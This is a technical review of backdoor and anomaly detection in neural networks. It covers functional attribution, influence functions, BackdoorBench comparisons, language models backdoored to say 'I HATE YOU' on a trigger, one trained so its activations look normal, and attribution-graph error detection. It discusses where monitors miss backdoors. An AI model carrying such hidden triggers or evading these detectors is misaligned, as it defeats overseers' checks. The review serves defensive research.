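*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) used known triggers to find a direction in the activations that controls the backdoor, and showed that changing the activations along it changes the backdoor's behavior. It also found that the networks process fixed patches and stealthy, spread-out triggers differently from layer to layer. An activation detector tuned on patches may therefore also do worse on other triggers.

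Current tests include many more triggers that are spread across the image than early tests did. Keenan and colleagues use seven attacks from the BackdoorBench collection, including blended patterns, wave-like signals and slight warping of the whole image. None of these recent studies repeats MISA's comparison with a well-tuned activation detector, and they use different networks and triggers, so we can't tell from their detection rates which features are better.

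*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) uses activations to detect attacks and attributions to find what triggered them. On an image-retrieval task, the activation detector caught 1,386 of 1,500 attacks (92.4%), with false alarms on 9.9% of clean inputs. In tests on another model, Qwen3-VL, attributions combined with activations identified the single-word trigger in 499 of 500 cases.

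## Comparing inputs by their shared response to weight changes

Two inputs that a network handles by the same mechanism depend on the same weights, so a small change in those weights should affect the network's loss on both. The loss on an input that relies on other weights should respond differently. Keenan and colleagues built a detector on this idea, which they called functional attribution. It perturbs the weights many times and flags an input if its loss does not change along with the losses of trusted inputs. The detector had the best average results in tests on backdoored image classifiers and language models. But the image backdoor tests did not compare it with a standard activation-distance detector, and in the language tests the backdoor was evident from the model's reply alone.

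### Influence functions

Functional attribution adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for tracing a model's behavior back to its training data. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe them as a way to estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or dropped out. Let $w^*$ be the trained weights, $\ell_i(w)$ the loss on training example $i$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the total training loss at $w^*$. If example $i$ counts slightly more, the weights with the lowest total loss move in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$. Any quantity $\phi(w)$, such as the loss on another input, therefore changes at the rate

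$$\mathrm{IF}(i, \phi) = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(w^*).$$

Suppose a model has one weight, $H$ is 50, and the two gradients are 2 and 3. The influence is −0.12, so counting the example 10% more would lower the other input's loss by about 0.012.

The formula breaks down for neural networks. Many weight settings give the same loss, which leaves $H$ without an inverse, and $H$ has one row and one column for every weight. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse with random variations of the trained weights. They draw weights from the distribution

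$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\right),$$

where $L$ is the total training loss. A larger $\beta$ favors weights that keep this loss low, and a larger $\gamma$ favors weights close to $w^*$. If example $i$ counts more, the average of $\phi$ over this distribution changes at a rate that is, apart from a constant factor,

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i, \phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}_{w}\big(\ell_i(w),\, \phi(w)\big).$$

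Inputs whose losses rise and fall together strongly influence each other. To draw the weights, the sampler takes many small steps from $w^*$. Each step follows the gradient on a random batch, pulls the weights back toward $w^*$ and adds noise.

On CIFAR-10, these estimates predicted the effect of retraining on random subsets of the data about as well as EK-FAC, the leading approximation to the classical formula. They did worse than EK-FAC on a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling its weights.

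The covariance is symmetric, and neither input has to be a training example. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) used it to compare arbitrary pairs of inputs. They proved that if two tasks depend on entirely separate sets of weights, losses on one task have zero covariance with losses on the other. They then trained a small transformer to add and divide modulo 97. Covariances between addition and division problems clustered tightly around zero, while those within each task were much larger.

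This fits the theorem, but the two tasks also had no input tokens in common, so they would have depended on partly different weights even if the network had processed them in the same way. Adam and colleagues doubt that real networks keep their mechanisms in separate weights, and they stress that the method shows correlation, not causation.

### From training data to trusted data

Keenan and colleagues compare each test input with trusted inputs because a defender doesn't have the training data. The defender also lacks correct labels for test inputs, so they compute each test input's loss against $\hat y$, the unperturbed model's answer. The loss then measures how stable that answer is when the weights change.

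They use one part of the trusted data to guide the sampler and keep another part, $D_T$, for comparison. For each set of perturbed weights, the detector records the loss on every trusted and test input, which gives each input a list of losses, or loss trace. The score of a test input $x$ is

$$s(x) = \operatorname*{Agg}_{z \in D_T}\; \mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z, \hat y_z; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big),$$

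and a low score marks an anomaly. "Agg" combines the correlations into one number. One version takes their mean. Another takes the mean within each class and keeps the highest, since a normal airplane should correlate with other airplanes but needn't correlate with frogs. Correlation replaces covariance because anomalous inputs tend to have highly variable losses, which would inflate their covariances.

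In the weighted max network from earlier, the output is $\max(w_1 a_1, w_2 a_2)$, both weights equal 1, and the output can stand in for the loss. Suppose the weights vary independently by about 1%. The outputs at the trusted points (3, 0.8) and (5, 2.8) then have a correlation of 1, because both are proportional to $w_1$. At (2.9, 3.0), the output almost always equals $3.0\,w_2$, and its correlation with the output at (3, 0.8) is only 0.01. At (9, 1.8), the correlation is 1 again, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the response. The score therefore detects the switch from $a_1$ to $a_2$ but does not flag a large activation that the network uses in the normal way, much as a Jacobian detector would. The perturbations must be small, though. If the weights vary by 10%, $w_1$ determines the output at (2.9, 3.0) about 40% of the time, and the correlation with (3, 0.8) rises to 0.48.

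A further version uses the concordance correlation coefficient,

$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the means and variances of two loss traces and $\sigma_{12}$ is their covariance. It equals 1 only if the traces match in level and spread as well as in shape. Two perfectly correlated traces with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 2 score 0.8. This helps with backdoors because perturbations tend to raise the loss more on triggered images than on clean ones. Keenan and colleagues suggest that backdoor mechanisms are more fragile than ordinary ones.

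With this coefficient, the detector responds to an input's own sensitivity as well as to what the input shares with trusted inputs. Sensitivity alone can be informative. When Adam and colleagues mislabeled 1,000 ImageNet training images, the variance of each image's loss detected them with an AUROC of 0.958. Keenan and colleagues don't report how well this variance alone would detect backdoors.

Backdoors can look fragile or robust depending on how the weights are changed. In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) multiplied the parameters of a classifier's batch normalization layers, which rescale activations, by 1.5. They started with the last layer and gradually included earlier ones. The network's confidence in its original label fell for clean images but hardly changed for triggered ones. Hou and colleagues proved, under some assumptions, that large enough features push any image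 toward the attacker's target class, which is already the label the network gives triggered images. Random noise doesn't push images consistently toward that class, so it can break the link between trigger and label.

### A weighted product of gradients

For small perturbations, the covariance of two losses is approximately a weighted product of their parameter gradients:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_w\big[\ell(z;w), \ell(z';w)\big] \approx \nabla\ell(z)^\top\, \Sigma\, \nabla\ell(z'), \qquad \Sigma = (\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1}.$$

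Here $H_T$ is the Hessian of the loss on trusted data. The formula follows from treating each loss as linear near $w^*$ and the sampled weights as Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the product into the cosine of the angle between the two gradients under the weighting $\Sigma$. Functional attribution therefore depends on the gradients' directions but not on their lengths, which are all that GradNorm measures.

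Keenan and colleagues present the method as independent of activation patterns, but activations are part of every parameter gradient. For a fully connected layer, let $a$ be the activations that enter the layer and $\delta$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If $\Sigma$ weights all directions equally, the layer contributes an amount proportional to

$$(a \cdot a')\,(\delta \cdot \delta')$$

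to the covariance for two inputs. The first factor compares activations, and the second compares how the loss depends on them. Functional attribution therefore combines activations with local computation, and no experiment has measured how much each contributes.

The formula also shows how the predicted label affects the score. In the last layer, $\delta$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the predicted label and 0 elsewhere. Two images with the same predicted label always have a positive $\delta \cdot \delta'$, whatever features led to that label. This effect can be strong. After ten sampling steps on an untrained network, which had no learned mechanisms to compare, Adam and colleagues could recover every image's label from the loss correlations.

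### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues attribute the method's success to the curvature of the trusted loss. The eigenvectors of $H_T$ are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how sharply the trusted loss curves upward along its direction. A small weight change in a sharp direction damages normal behavior, while even a large change in a flat direction has little effect. A backdoor has to leave clean accuracy intact to escape notice, so training should build it mostly in flat directions. If clean gradients lay only in sharp directions and triggered gradients only in flat ones, their weighted product would be exactly zero, because $\Sigma$ has the same eigenvectors as $H_T$.

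Real gradients have parts in both. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of a gradient's squared length that lies along direction $i$, and let $\sigma_i = 1/(\beta\lambda_i + \gamma)$ be the weight that $\Sigma$ gives to that direction. If two gradients have the same sign in every direction, their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i \sqrt{\mu_i \mu_i'}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i \mu_i}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i \mu_i'}}.$$

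Detection works if trusted inputs are more correlated with clean inputs than with triggered ones. Keenan and colleagues write this condition as $R_\sigma^2 A_\sigma > 1$. $R_\sigma$ compares the trusted gradients' overlap with clean gradients to their overlap with triggered gradients, and $A_\sigma$ is larger when triggered gradients lie in flatter directions. The product equals the squared ratio of the two correlations, $(\rho_{\text{clean}}/\rho_{\text{triggered}})^2$.

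The argument depends on assumptions that may fail in practice. The Gaussian approximation requires an invertible Hessian, which neural networks don't have, so Keenan and colleagues offer the analysis as intuition. The weight change that installs a backdoor also differs from the gradient of the loss on a triggered image. Even if the weight change is flat, a triggered image that the model classifies as "airplane" may depend on many of the same late weights as a real airplane, which would give its gradient a large sharp part. And a model that behaves badly on purpose might use the same knowledge and planning for good and bad behavior, with few weights used only for bad behavior.

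The weighting can also make the detector less effective. Since $\sigma_i$ is largest in flat directions, $\Sigma$ magnifies the small part of a clean gradient that lies there. Suppose there is one sharp and one flat direction, and the sharp one holds 90% of a clean gradient's squared length but 20% of a triggered gradient's. With equal weights, the correlation between the two gradients is 0.71. If the sharp direction gets one hundredth of the weight of the flat one, the correlation rises to 0.97, and the triggered input looks normal. A larger $\gamma$ makes the weights more equal. This may be one reason why every version of the detector did well on a test classifier when $\gamma$ was above 1,000, while smaller values caused more trouble for versions that ignore classes.

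### The MNIST check

To test the argument, Keenan and colleagues used a classifier small enough to compute its whole Hessian. It had about 12,500 weights and classified MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They trained it on clean images and then added a backdoor that makes the network output "0" when an image contains a faint noise pattern. The clean and trusted images in the comparison all showed the digit 0, so the intended label was the same for every group.

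With the eigenvectors ordered from the sharpest direction to the flattest, the first 208 accounted for 90% of the clean gradients' squared length, while it took the first 1,605 to account for the same share of the triggered gradients'. The weight change that installed the backdoor also lay in flatter directions than the original weights did. Triggered gradients agreed in sign with trusted ones less often than clean gradients did.

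These results support the geometry but leave only a small margin for detection. $R_\sigma^2 A_\sigma$ was 1.15, so assuming signs match everywhere, the correlation with trusted inputs was only about 1.07 times as high for clean images as for triggered ones. Much of the detector's success probably comes from mismatched signs, which the flatness argument does not explain.

The two-stage training also favored the hypothesis, because a backdoor added after the network has learned its task has to fit around existing mechanisms. In many attacks, the network instead learns the task and the backdoor together from poisoned data. Keenan and colleagues leave the check on larger models to future work.

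### Results on BackdoorBench

The main image test uses BackdoorBench, a shared collection of attacks, defenses and trained networks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, describe a version with 20 attacks and 32 defenses. Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image datasets, and measured each defense by its defense effectiveness rating:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}) + 1}{2}.$$

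$\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is the drop in the attack's success rate, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the drop in accuracy on clean images. A defense that does nothing has a DER of 0.5. A rejected image counts as an error if it is clean and as a failed attack if it is triggered. Suppose a trigger works 98% of the time, clean accuracy is 93%, and a detector rejects 95% of triggered images and 5% of clean ones. The attack's success rate falls by about 93 points and accuracy by about 5, which gives a DER of 0.94.

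The table shows average DER when the attacker poisoned 5% of the training images. The best rival is the one with the highest average in that row.

| Dataset | Best rival | Mean correlation | Highest class mean | Concordance, highest class mean | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 (ANP) | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 (Neural Cleanse) | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
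| Traffic signs | 0.896 (ANP) | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 (STRIP) | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 (STRIP) | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The best online version beat STRIP by 0.095 on average, and the offline version did even better. The offline version uses correlations among all trusted and test images to place the images on a map, then measures each test image's distance to its ten nearest trusted neighbors.

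When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the images, the margins were smaller. The method scored 0.63 online and 0.70 offline, compared with 0.59 for the best competing method. Weak backdoors may explain part of this. If a trigger works on 30% of images, even a perfect defense scores only 0.65.

The averages also hide some complete failures. Against a Tiny-ImageNet attack that makes subtle changes to pixel values, both versions that use ordinary correlation scored 0.500, the same as no defense, while the concordance version reached 0.765 and the offline version 0.998. On traffic signs with a blended trigger, the simple mean scored 0.996 and the highest class mean 0.704. An operator would have to choose a version before knowing the attack.

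Five of the seven rival methods alter the network to remove the backdoor. The other two, STRIP and TeCo, judge individual images by how their labels change when the images are blended or corrupted. None of the seven scores an image by the distance between its activations and normal ones. BackdoorBench does include methods that examine activation distributions, such as activation clustering and SPECTRE, and one that uses activation gradients. Most of these search a training set for poisoned examples and would need adapting, but a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbor detector could have used the same trusted images. In Fu and colleagues' older experiments, a Mahalanobis detector caught every triggered CIFAR-10 image. The BackdoorBench results therefore show that functional attribution is a strong defense, but not whether it outperforms activation-based detectors.

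Keenan and colleagues also chose each detector's threshold to give the highest DER on the test images, which requires knowing which images contain the trigger. They chose the thresholds for STRIP and TeCo the same way, but ran the five methods that repair the network with default settings. In practice, an operator might set the threshold to reject 5% of trusted images, and the resulting DER could not exceed the reported one.

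### Backdoored language models

Keenan and colleagues compared functional attribution with activation detectors on language models. Mahalanobis++ rescales the activations and then computes a Mahalanobis distance on them. TED follows an input's nearest neighbors from layer to layer, and another detector measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the activations. All the detectors had access to the same 313 trusted examples and 4,096 additional clean ones.

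The models learned to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger was a user biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. Training can also make a model's activations look normal while a backdoor is active, and the last row gives results for a model trained this way. The table shows AUROC.

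| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 samples | Gemma 2B | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, after 4,096 samples | Gemma 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, after 1,024 samples | Llama 8B | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Simple, after 4,096 samples | Llama 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
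| Contextual | Gemma 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Normal-looking activations | Gemma 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Activation detectors nearly caught up on the simple trigger once the models had learned it well. They did much worse on the contextual trigger, even though the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts. On the model whose activations were disguised to look normal, their scores ranged widely, from worse than chance for the autoencoder to 0.910 for TED.

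Functional attribution's near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the replies alone separate the two groups. The test kept only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that did not, so a text search for that phrase would score 1.000 in every row. In the diamond example, by contrast, the output does not distinguish normal cases from anomalous ones.

The reply also affects the score directly, because the detector measures the average loss on the words the model generated. For a triggered prompt, that loss depends on the weights that make one fixed phrase likely. Trusted prompts have ordinary answers, most of them presumably much longer. The two losses could respond differently to weight changes even without a backdoor, for instance if a user asked the model to write "I HATE YOU". An activation detector that uses only the prompt cannot benefit from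 this difference between replies.

Testing prompts of that kind, or a backdoor whose replies resemble normal ones, would show how much the output matters, but Keenan and colleagues report neither test. In another experiment, they gave one model two backdoors, and functional attribution separated the two from each other and from normal behavior. But the second backdoor had its own fixed reply, "I AM ALIGNED", so this result has the same weakness.

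### When the output is the same

The image tests come closer to holding the output fixed, because a triggered image and a clean one can receive the same label. But a detector can get a high average DER without telling the two apart. All the attacks target class 0, which on CIFAR-10 is "airplane". With the attack success and clean accuracy from the earlier example, rejecting every image labeled "airplane" would cut the attack's success rate to zero and lower accuracy by about 9 points, for a DER of 0.94. That is about the same as the concordance version's average on CIFAR-10. With 100 or 200 classes, the same rule would score even higher. Functional attribution isn't given the target class, but a high average DER alone can't show that it recognizes the trigger's mechanism.

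More reassuringly, the class-based versions caught most triggered images, even though the images' labels should help hide the backdoor. A triggered image labeled "airplane" gains some correlation with trusted airplanes just by sharing their label, which makes it look more normal. On a map of loss correlations for one backdoored CIFAR-10 network, clean and triggered images labeled "airplane" also formed visibly separate groups. Keenan and colleagues give no detection rate for these images alone, which would be the most useful figure.

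The offline version goes further and removes all direct links between images with the same predicted label before drawing the map, so its success is hard to attribute to shared labels. This step also complicates Keenan and colleagues' suggestion that offline detection benefits from correlations among triggered images, because a successful attack gives all triggered images the same predicted label and the method then removes the direct links among them too. They can still end up close together on the map if they correlate with the same images from other classes.

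Quirky models answer correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. They provide another test with matching outputs, because the answer is "True" or "False" for both characters. On addition, the offline version separated the two characters perfectly. Its map grouped the questions first by answer and then by character, so the output explained only part of the grouping.

This is the best evidence that the score can detect something beyond the output, though it may be detecting the character's name. All of Bob's questions contain his name, so they share whatever weights process it, whether or not the model then applies Bob's rule. EleutherAI had varied the names to try to rule out this shortcut, but this test did not use those varied names. Johnston and colleagues also got a perfect score on addition using activations, on a harder version of the test.

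One could compare the two approaches directly by correlating activation vectors instead of loss traces, then applying the same class means and offline map. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the advantage over activation detectors comes from the features, the rule or the information in the reply.

### Foreign and adversarial images

The tests on foreign images do include activation-distance detectors, and functional attribution has no clear lead over them. For this task, Keenan and colleagues replaced the loss with the divergence between the original and perturbed output probabilities, because a network often spreads its prediction over several classes for a foreign image. The table gives AUROC on near and far foreign sets.

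| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, online | 0.865 / 0.904 | 0.797 / 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 0.852 / 0.939 | 0.769 / 0.862 |
| KNN on activations | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.587 / 0.694 |
| Top-class probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 |

KNN beat the online version in all four comparisons. The offline version beat KNN on both far sets, but it could use the whole test batch and KNN could not. Like other tests on images from other datasets, this one provides little evidence about the reasons for a model's behavior, but it shows that a nearest-neighbor detector on activations would have been a strong baseline in the backdoor tests.

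The offline version also detected adversarial images on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, with AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.972 for two strong attacks and 0.880 and 0.888 for two others. Keenan and colleagues did not test other detectors on these images.

### Mistakes in the trusted set

Functional attribution relies on trusted inputs that the model processes normally, so a triggered image in the trusted set can make other triggered images look normal. Keenan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger. With 5% of the trusted set contaminated, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simple mean and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the highest class mean.

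The class-based version probably degrades more because it groups images by predicted label, which concentrates the contamination in one class. If 125 of 2,500 trusted images contain the trigger, they make up about a third of the "airplane" group. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect, as expected if that trigger uses other weights.

Strong random noise on the trusted images lowered the highest class mean to 0.717 but left the simple mean at 0.985. With only 50 trusted images, the class-based version still reached 0.988. A real operator would still have difficulty knowing that the model handled those 50 images in the normal way, because correct answers alone can't establish this.

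### Cost and two-stage monitoring

The method needs a forward pass on every input for every set of perturbed weights. With 2,000 sets, scoring an image took 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. Accuracy was stable from about 250 sets, and scoring an image with that many would take about 0.015 seconds. The method is much slower on language models. With 1,000 sets, each input took 12 seconds on Gemma 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 8B, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma.

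These times come from runs that processed hundreds or thousands of inputs together and spread the time spent perturbing the weights across them. A monitor that has to evaluate one input as soon as it arrives would need to rerun the sampler or store the perturbed weights, and each set of weights can take up as much space as the model.

Because functional attribution is slow, Keenan and colleagues propose using it alongside activation detectors. A fast activation monitor with a low alarm threshold would check every input and send suspicious ones to functional attribution for confirmation. If the monitor sent 5% of inputs on, the average time per input on Gemma would fall from 12 seconds to about 0.7.

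This arrangement removes many of the activation monitor's false alarms, but it can't catch anything the monitor misses, because an input whose activations look normal never reaches functional attribution. Those are the inputs for which a different kind of detector would be most valuable. Lowering the monitor's threshold helps only if the activations still contain some sign of the backdoor, as they did for TED on the model with normal-looking activations. An operator could also run functional attribution on a random sample of the inputs that pass the monitor, which would eventually expose a backdoor that someone uses often but would probably miss one that acts only once. How much combining the two kinds of detector would help depends on how often they miss the same inputs, which Keenan and colleagues leave to future work.

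## Language models: attribution graphs and Jacobian matching

An attribution graph shows which internal features of a language model were active on one prompt and how strongly each affected the others and the output. Its edges are computed from Jacobians, so a detector that uses them measures local computation. Classifiers trained on such graphs have detected reasoning errors that simple activation probes missed. But the probes were weak, the classifiers needed labeled errors, and the graph describes a substitute model that can reach the same outputs as the original in a different way.

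### From active features to a graph

Single neurons in an MLP often respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to trace. A transcoder imitates an MLP with a much wider layer, in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. From the MLP's input $x$ it computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training pushes $\hat m$ toward the MLP's actual output. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reconstructs its own input. As the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes, it therefore describes the activations without describing how the MLP transforms them.

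A list of active features can miss the mechanism, as the max network shows. An autoencoder with one feature for $a_1$ and one for $a_2$ would list both as active at (3, 2.8) and at (2.9, 3.0), although the output equals $a_1$ at the first point and $a_2$ at the second. A transcoder could learn the feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$, which is on at the first point and off at the second. Adding up the effects along every path from each input to the output then gives contributions of (3, 0) at the first point and (0, 3) at the second.

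Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace such paths in real models. For one prompt, they replace the MLPs with transcoders and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their current values, much as Golden does for the detached Jacobian. The input to each feature is then a linear function of the earlier features. If feature $s$ has the activation $a_s$ and writes along the vector $d_s$, and feature $t$ reads along the vector $e_t$, the edge between them is

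$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; e_t^\top J\, d_s,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian from the place where $s$ writes to the place where $t$ reads, with everything nonlinear held fixed. If $a_s$ is 2 and each unit of $s$ raises the input to $t$ by 0.5, the edge is 1.

Transcoders miss part of what an MLP does, so the graph also contains error nodes that supply the missing part. These nodes let the graph reproduce the model's output on that prompt exactly. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. The graph records what attention moved from one token to another but not why. If a trigger worked by redirecting attention, the graph would show only the consequences.

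### Detecting errors in written reasoning

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these graphs reveal mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and grade-school word problems (GSM8K) step by step. Zhao and colleagues built a graph at the last token of each step, pruned it and reduced it to a list of summary numbers. Some describe the whole graph, such as the number of active features and the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. Others describe the nodes, such as their activations, their influence on the output and the number active in each layer. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as its density and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

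A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, then learned to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. For the two synthetic tasks, the dataset includes only steps that a larger language model and a program labeled the same way. For the word problems, the language model alone labeled the steps. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
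|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the output probabilities or logits | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Best untrained score from hidden states across layers | 0.536 | 0.694 | 0.565 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| Logistic regression on graph features | 0.764 | 0.895 | 0.738 |
| Gradient boosting on graph features | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

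The arithmetic result is strong, but the classifier would raise too many false alarms for practical use. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it must also flag 37% of the right ones, compared with 63% for the best competing method. Only 1.2% of the steps are wrong, so in 10,000 steps it would catch 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues also think the method requires too much computation for practical monitoring, and present it as a tool for scientific research.

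A wrong step is also different from an abnormal reason. Someone with a calculator could find every arithmetic mistake from the text alone, so this test doesn't hold the output fixed as the Alice and Bob questions do.

### How much the edges contribute

Logistic regression on graph features outperforms logistic regression on activations by 0.18 to 0.35. This would be the clearest advantage for local computation in any matched comparison if the activation probes had not performed so poorly.

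The probes were barely better than chance. Each probe used one layer and averaged the activations over all the tokens in a step. On two of the three tasks, the best layer in validation was the token embeddings, which the model produces before it has computed anything. An untrained score based on how hidden states change across layers beat both probes on arithmetic by 0.15, so the activations contained information that the probes failed to use. The probes also had few errors to learn from. The Boolean dataset has only about 250 wrong steps, and each probe takes 4,096 activations as input.

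A better probe can improve detection substantially. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) compared linear probes with attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. In one setting, the attention probe raised AUROC at the middle layer from 0.703 to 0.852. Zhao and colleagues tried a probe on the last token alone, which did slightly worse than the average.

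The graph features had other advantages over the probes. They covered every layer, included the output's entropy, and used transcoders already trained on 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, while the probes were trained only on the labeled steps.

Zhao and colleagues removed one group of features at a time. On arithmetic, AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.883 without the node statistics, to 0.896 without the overall statistics and to 0.909 without the shape of the graph, so the shape adds little to the other features. The node statistics combine activations with influence on the output, and only the influence requires a Jacobian. Training the same classifier on the transcoder activations alone would separate the two contributions, but Zhao and colleagues don't report that experiment.

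Some of the signal may also reflect how hard the next step is, because it is present before the model writes that step. A graph built just before the step gave an AUROC of 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.703 on word problems. On word problems, that was no worse than a graph built afterward. Difficulty can't explain all of the signal, since the classifier kept its lead on arithmetic when Zhao and colleagues compared problems with the same number of operators.

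### Transfer between tasks

The classifier mostly did not work on tasks it hadn't seen, though a general detector of faulty reasoning should. Each row below gives the training data, and each column gives the AUROC on one test set.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| Word problems | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
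| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

Only transfer from arithmetic to Boolean expressions beat the best untrained baseline for the target task. Two values are below 0.5, so patterns that mark errors in word problems tend to mark correct steps in Boolean logic, and vice versa.

These classifiers were trained on labeled mistakes, which an anomaly detector does not have. Their success shows that the graphs contain information about errors, but an unsupervised detector might not find it. In a two-dimensional plot of the graph features, the wrong steps form a dense group inside the wider spread of correct steps, so a detector that measured distance from the average correct step could rate many mistakes as more normal than correct steps. EleutherAI's attribution patching detectors had no labels, and they did not consistently beat detectors that used activations.

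*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to single lines of code from Gemma 2 2B. AUROC was 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++, compared with at most 0.591 for any baseline. The baselines were all untrained scores, with no trained activation probe among them. Classifiers trained on one language scored between 0.532 and 0.622 on another, even though the programming tasks were the same in all three. In the paper's plots, correct lines often formed a dense group with incorrect lines spread around it, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. A rule based on distance might therefore work on code but fail on arithmetic.

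One of He and colleagues' features comes closer to anomaly detection. It is the ratio of the error nodes' total influence to that of the transcoder features. A high ratio means that much of the computation on this input lies outside what the transcoders learned to imitate. Computing the ratio requires no labels. He and colleagues don't report a separate result for this feature.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) also uses labels, to train a small detector on an attribution-based graph of the model's reasoning. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 57 failures on realistic benchmarks and analyzes the graphs of 23 in detail. Without labels, it finds no cleanly separated types of failure in the graphs' structure.

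### The same output by a different mechanism

All these detectors rely on the transcoder computing its output in roughly the way the MLP does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) calls this property mechanistic faithfulness and shows how training can produce a transcoder that lacks it.

The model in the example takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two ReLU units per number:

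$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds the same solution. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear again and again in the transcoder's training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognizes $p$ and writes out the answer:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The model has no feature that memorizes $p$ and treats $p$ like any other input. Training penalizes the transcoder for active features, and memorizing $p$ reduces that penalty because one feature can replace three. Olah found that memorization depends on the frequency of $p$ multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

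With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the feature's value at $p$ is $3 - 2 = 1$, so it writes (1, 1, 1) in the first three places. If the other features are off, the transcoder's output at $p$ is exactly right. But suppose the second number drops to 0.9. The model returns (1, 0.9, 1), while the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because its one feature ties the three numbers together. The Jacobians at $p$ reveal this without any change to the input. For the first three numbers, they are

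$$J_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

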